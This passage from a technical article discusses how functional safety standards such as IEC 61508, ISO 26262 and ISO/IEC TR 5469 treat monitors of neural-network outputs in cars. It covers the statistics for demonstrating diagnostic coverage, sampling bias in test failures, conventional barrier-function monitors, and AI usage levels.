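On this reading, a monitor that only raises an alarm is probably outside the entry too, if conventional software then slows the car. A monitor that corrects the output, for example by adding a pedestrian the network seems to have missed, is much closer to fault correction. An assessor could still object to the alarm-only version because the description mentions supervisory actions. If the entry doesn't apply, the engineer avoids a recommendation against her monitor but still has no coverage figure for it.

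IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition keeps the normative annex on choosing software techniques, which contains Table A.2 in the current edition. None of the draft's Annexes A to H is devoted to AI. The draft was still open to change, so an engineer who relies on the Table A.2 entry should check its wording in the final edition.

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) avoid the question by keeping both the AI and its monitor out of the safety function. Their system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, and shows operators how uncertain each prediction is. A separate conventional system shuts down the refuelling if the measured concentration gets too high. A faulty monitor might cause an unnecessary intervention, but it can't prevent the shutdown. This works because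 an ordinary sensor can measure the hydrogen directly, whereas a car has no equally simple sensor for detecting a person in the road.

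## What a designer can claim instead of a table rating

Both standards accept diagnostics that their tables don't list, provided the designer has evidence for the coverage. Under IEC 61508-2, an unlisted technique still has to detect the faults in Table A.1. *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended* (2025), a support page from the industrial controls maker Omron, describes the table's entries as requirements.

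The standards define diagnostic coverage in terms of hardware faults, so catching a network's wrong outputs adds nothing to it. The designer can still measure what share of the wrong outputs the monitor catches and report that figure separately from the hardware metrics. To justify a figure of 60%, 90% or 99%, the designer needs a set of cases where the network was dangerously wrong and a record of whether the monitor raised an alarm in time in each case.

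### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor catches a share C of dangerous wrong outputs, and the failures in a test are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is C^n. A monitor with 90% coverage has a 4.7% chance of catching 29 out of 29, because 0.9^29 = 0.047. If the engineer's monitor catches all 29, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 90%. The general condition is

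C^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln C

If the test allows one miss, she has to add the chance of exactly one:

C^n + n × C^(n−1) × (1 − C) ≤ 0.05

The last column of the table uses the earlier assumption of one dangerous wrong output per 10,000 hours of driving.

| Coverage to show | Failures needed, no misses | Failures needed, one miss allowed | Driving needed, no misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
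| 60% | 6 | 10 | 60,000 hours |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 290,000 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 3 million hours |

A test fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need about a year to collect the evidence for 90% diagnostic coverage and ten years for 99%.

A monitor is likely to pass the test only if its true coverage is well above the coverage being claimed. In the test with 29 failures, a monitor with a true coverage of 95% has a 23% chance of passing, and one with 99% has a 75% chance.

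Before she starts, the engineer must also decide how many misses to allow. Suppose she plans for 29 failures, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 46. A monitor with 90% coverage would pass this two-stage test 7.2% of the time, so her confidence is about 93% instead of 95%.

She might argue for a confidence level of 70%, which ISO 26262 accepts for failure rates from field returns. That would reduce the numbers in the second column to 3, 12 and 120. Clause 9.5 of the technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends that designers derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the confidence level, but it doesn't specify which confidence level to use.

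Each separate dangerous event counts as one failure, however many images it spans. If the network misses one person for ten seconds and the monitor flags all 300 images, the monitor has caught one failure.

### The mix of failures

The calculation also assumes that the tested failures are a random sample from the *failure population*, which is the set of wrong outputs that would occur in use, weighted by how often each would occur. This assumption matters more than the sample size. To see why, an engineer can borrow the arithmetic of ISO's formula for an element with several failure modes, K_DC = X × K_x + Y × K_y + Z × K_z, and apply it to wrong outputs. The figures below are invented.

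| Kind of failure | Caught by the monitor | Share in the test | Share in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted input, such as mud on the lens | 99% | 70% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar scene | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Ordinary miss, such as the dark coat | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| **Coverage** | | **90.3%** | **50.8%** |

The monitor is the same in both columns, but the share of failures it misses is five times as large in use as in the test.

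A test set can easily contain too many corrupted images, because an engineer can make any number of them by adding blur or noise but has to find ordinary misses one at a time. If all 29 failures in her test came from corrupted images, this monitor would have a 75% chance of passing. If it passed, she would claim 90% coverage for a monitor that catches about half of the failures on the road. Adding a thousand more corrupted images would only make her more certain of the 99% detection rate for corrupted images in the first row.

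For this monitor, a claim of 90% holds only if ordinary misses make up less than about 7% to 11% of failures, depending on how the rest divide between the other two kinds. A claim of 60% holds until ordinary misses reach about 47% of failures. The lower claim is much easier to defend, partly because it takes fewer failures to support, but mostly because it still holds if the estimated mix of failures is far off.

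The engineer can estimate the mix from a random sample of failures. If 10 out of 100 are ordinary misses, the 95% confidence interval for their share is roughly 5% to 18%. Even if she knew the three capture rates exactly, and the other two kinds occurred in the same proportion to each other as in the test, coverage would lie between 84% and 94%.

### Where the failures come from

The random sample is hard to get. Suppose the test cars save a recording whenever the monitor raises an alarm or the driver brakes. Out of 100 dangerous misses, the monitor catches 50, and the driver brakes for 10 of the others. The recordings contain 60 misses, of which the monitor caught 50, so its coverage appears to be 83% when it is 50%. To avoid this, the engineer has to pick stretches of driving at random and have people label them without knowing what the monitor did.

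Simulation produces failures faster. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research, standards and regulation, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) say that generating hazardous scenarios safely and efficiently is a significant advantage, but they warn about the gap between simulation and reality. Simulation also poses a problem for coverage claims, because whoever writes the scenarios chooses how often each kind of failure occurs.

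In clause 10.2.5, the Bureau of Indian Standards similarly says it is appropriate to include more examples of rare, high-impact events in the input data, so that their frequency reflects the risk instead of the actual probability. This is a sensible way to look for the worst weaknesses, but the raw score on such a test doesn't measure the share of failures the monitor would catch in use. The engineer can use the enriched test to measure how well the monitor catches each kind of failure, and then put each kind's share of failures in real driving into the formula.

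Retraining the network makes the old evidence doubtful. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and so makes earlier proofs or validations obsolete. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. The engineer's stored failures came from the old network. The new one may get many of those scenes right, and the mistakes that remain may be harder for the monitor to catch. If retraining halves the failure rate, collecting another 29 failures also takes twice as much driving.

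The engineer might then be able to claim, for example, with 95% confidence, that the monitor raises an alarm in time for at least 90% of the cases where version 12 of the network dangerously misses pedestrians during city driving in dry weather. Her evidence would be 46 separate incidents of this kind, which her team sampled at random. The monitor raised an alarm in time in 45 of them. This claim is much narrower than a table rating, but it concerns the failures she is worried about.

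Coverage of 90% may still fall far short of what the car needs. At the assumed error rate, it leaves 10,000 FIT undetected, while ISO 26262's ASIL D target is below 10 FIT. That target applies to random hardware failures, but if a designer wanted undetected wrong outputs to be about as rare, the monitor would have to catch 99.99% of all wrong outputs. To show this, it would have to catch nearly 30,000 wrong outputs without a miss, which would take 300 million hours of driving.

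### Making a conventional monitor the safety function

A designer can avoid needing a coverage figure by giving the whole safety requirement to a conventional monitor, one with no learned parts. This monitor keeps the car within safe limits whatever the network does.

According to Morikawa and Matsubara, the monitor must be sufficiently independent of the network. The designer must therefore analyse both common cause failures and cascading failures, in which a fault in one part spreads to another, and remove their causes. For example, the computer that runs the network might flood a shared data line and block the monitor's command to brake. The designer then develops the monitor to the SIL or ASIL that originally applied to the network, and can treat the network as not safety-related. Of the five safety concepts that Morikawa and Matsubara compare, only this one relies on system-level assurance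 and requires neither a reliable output nor a reliable development process from the network.

Clause 10.2.3 of the technical report describes this kind of monitor as a supervision function. In the simplest form, conventional software calculates an acceptable range for the output and limits the AI's request to that range. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that this doesn't usually suit a system that takes time to respond. For example, a car takes time to slow down, so limiting the requested speed doesn't help if the car is already too close to an obstacle to stop.

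For such systems, the clause suggests *barrier functions*. These use the state of the system, such as its position and speed, to define a region that the system can't leave as long as the conventional controller is able to intervene. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a barrier function could be

h = d − (t × v + v² / 2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The part in brackets is the stopping distance. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 50 kilometres per hour needs 19 metres. The monitor works as follows:

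1. A conventional algorithm measures d with lidar, and the wheels supply v.
2. While h is above zero, the network drives the car as it likes.
3. When h falls to zero, the monitor takes over and brakes, and the car stops just short of the obstacle.

As with the lidar check in Perception Simplex, the engineer doesn't need to know how often the network misses people.

Clause 10.2.2 covers a related design, in which a monitor detects a potentially unsafe action and switches to a back-up. For moving systems, it adds a condition that the braking example meets. The system must still be able to reach a safe state when the monitor decides to switch. An alarm raised when the car is 10 metres away at 50 kilometres per hour would be correct but too late. The clause also permits a monitor that itself uses AI, but the designer must justify how independent it is from the main system. A designer who chooses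 a learned monitor must again measure its coverage.

The table ratings become useful again in this design because the monitor's lidar, processor and wiring are hardware that can fail, which is what ISO wrote Annex D for. If the braking function is ASIL D, the engineer can use lockstep for the monitor's processor and take lockstep's high rating as a starting point. The conventional algorithm can also have weaknesses, such as poor performance in fog, and she still has to deal with those under ISO 21448.

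### The cost in availability

A monitor that does not use the network's output must allow for the worst case in everything the network could have judged. Suppose a person on the pavement might step into the road five metres ahead. With the braking figures above, the car is guaranteed to stop in time only at 21 kilometres per hour or less. At ten metres, the limit is 33 kilometres per hour. A good network could distinguish someone waiting for a bus from someone about to cross, but the monitor would slow the car for both.

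The Bureau of Indian Standards notes that, in the extreme case, simple limits can restrict an AI component so much that its behaviour just mimics the limiter and the AI adds no benefit. It also notes that the safe regions from barrier functions are typically conservative.

False alarms also reduce availability. If the lidar algorithm stops the car for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam once every 100 hours, a fleet of a million cars, each driven 300 hours a year, makes three million unnecessary stops a year. An unnecessary stop on a motorway can cause a crash, so the designer can't simply make the monitor more sensitive until it misses nothing.

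In the hydrogen refuelling system that Flehmig and colleagues designed, an emergency shutdown is expensive and disruptive, and the AI's forecasts give operators a chance to act before one is needed. This seems the best use of the arrangement, because the AI makes the plant easier to run and the safety argument doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy.

### When no conventional monitor exists

The design depends on a conventional algorithm that can recognise the danger. Flehmig and colleagues let the AI and the shutdown use the same hydrogen sensors, but they note that sharing sensors may not be possible if the AI interprets images, since a conventional controller may be unable to handle images reliably.

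Obstacles are fairly easy for a car to handle because they have a size and a position, but a police officer's hand signal is much harder. A conventional monitor could detect that someone is standing at the junction and stop the car, but it couldn't tell whether the officer is waving the car through. If the monitor stopped the car every time, the car would disobey the officer about as often as it obeyed.

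The system also needs a safe state it can reach. A car on a city street can usually just stop, but the monitor in an aircraft needs a back-up that can fly and land the plane, and that back-up may be as hard to build as the original function.

In such cases the designer has to reduce the risk some other way, for instance by keeping the car away from junctions with police officers, or go back to measuring coverage. She can also combine the two designs by assigning the full requirement for obstacles within the conventional monitor's range to that monitor, and using a measured coverage figure only for the dangers it can't recognise. The sampling problems would then apply to fewer dangers.

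### Usage levels and technology classes

The technical report gives an example scheme for sorting such designs. It combines a *usage level*, which describes the AI's role, with a *technology class*, which describes how far known methods can deal with the AI technology.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system; can make its decisions automatically | A network decides when to brake |
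| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A learned monitor reports suspected errors |
| B1 and B2 | Used only in development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decision-making | A tool helps to design the braking function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network chooses the speed, and a conventional monitor brakes |
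| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A network recognises voice commands for the radio |

In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In Class II, they can't do so fully, but they can identify additional requirements and methods that cover what is missing. In Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The Bureau of Indian Standards puts the ordinary software libraries that run a network in Class I, and says the trained model more likely belongs in Class II or III.

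At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may continue to learn while in use. At all other levels, learning must stop before the system goes into service, Class II needs the additional requirements, and Class III has no accepted solution.

The report's example for level A2 is AI that performs diagnostics. According to a note, the assessment can change depending on whether the diagnostic is critical to safety or a minor contributor among many. A learned monitor claimed to have 99% coverage is critical, so a high coverage claim brings closer scrutiny of the monitor itself.

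The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the *demand rate*, which is how often the safety system has to act. A network that drives the car affects how often the conventional monitor has to brake, so the design in the previous section looks like level C. Flehmig and colleagues classify their AI as level D, but its purpose is to help operators avoid emergency shutdowns, so an assessor could reasonably argue for level C. That classification would rule out continued learning and require the additional measures for a Class II model.

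KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, criticised this approach in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), before the technical report appeared. It objected that the usage levels don't account for the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A network that stops a small lawnmower and one that stops a lorry could both be level A1. The levels therefore can't replace a SIL or ASIL, which the engineer still has to get from a hazard analysis.

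### What the AI standards say about coverage figures

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers monitors, safe limits, redundancy and statistical evaluation but doesn't give a coverage percentage for any of them. The certification company Nemko explains, in a piece also titled *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, that the report is non-binding guidance and that nobody can certify compliance under it alone. An engineer can cite the report to support an architecture, but an assessor can't use it to confirm that a monitor achieves 90% diagnostic coverage.

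A successor with requirements, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is still in development. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical systems that use AI. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. Part 1 will contain the requirements. The scope published by DIN, the German standards body, includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as well as AI inside a safety function, but doesn't mention coverage figures. Designers are to use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards, so it doesn't replace IEC 61508's definition of diagnostic coverage.

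IEC 61508 leaves most of the subject to other documents. IEC says the third edition of Part 1 clarifies how AI fits within its scope, as a class of software technology, and refers to external guidance. ISO is also revising ISO 26262. It lists a draft that will replace the 2018 edition of Part 5, and the draft of Part 10, the guidelines, reached the voting stage in October 2026.

For road vehicles, the most specific document is ISO/PAS 8800 from December 2024. Its scope separates output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements (ISO, 2024), which is close to the distinction between wrong outputs and chip faults. It has a clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that the document recommends redundancy and robustness testing. In February,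 ISO registered proposals for a new version in several parts (ISO, 2026). It plans to put general requirements for any AI technology in Part 2 and machine-learning details in later parts.
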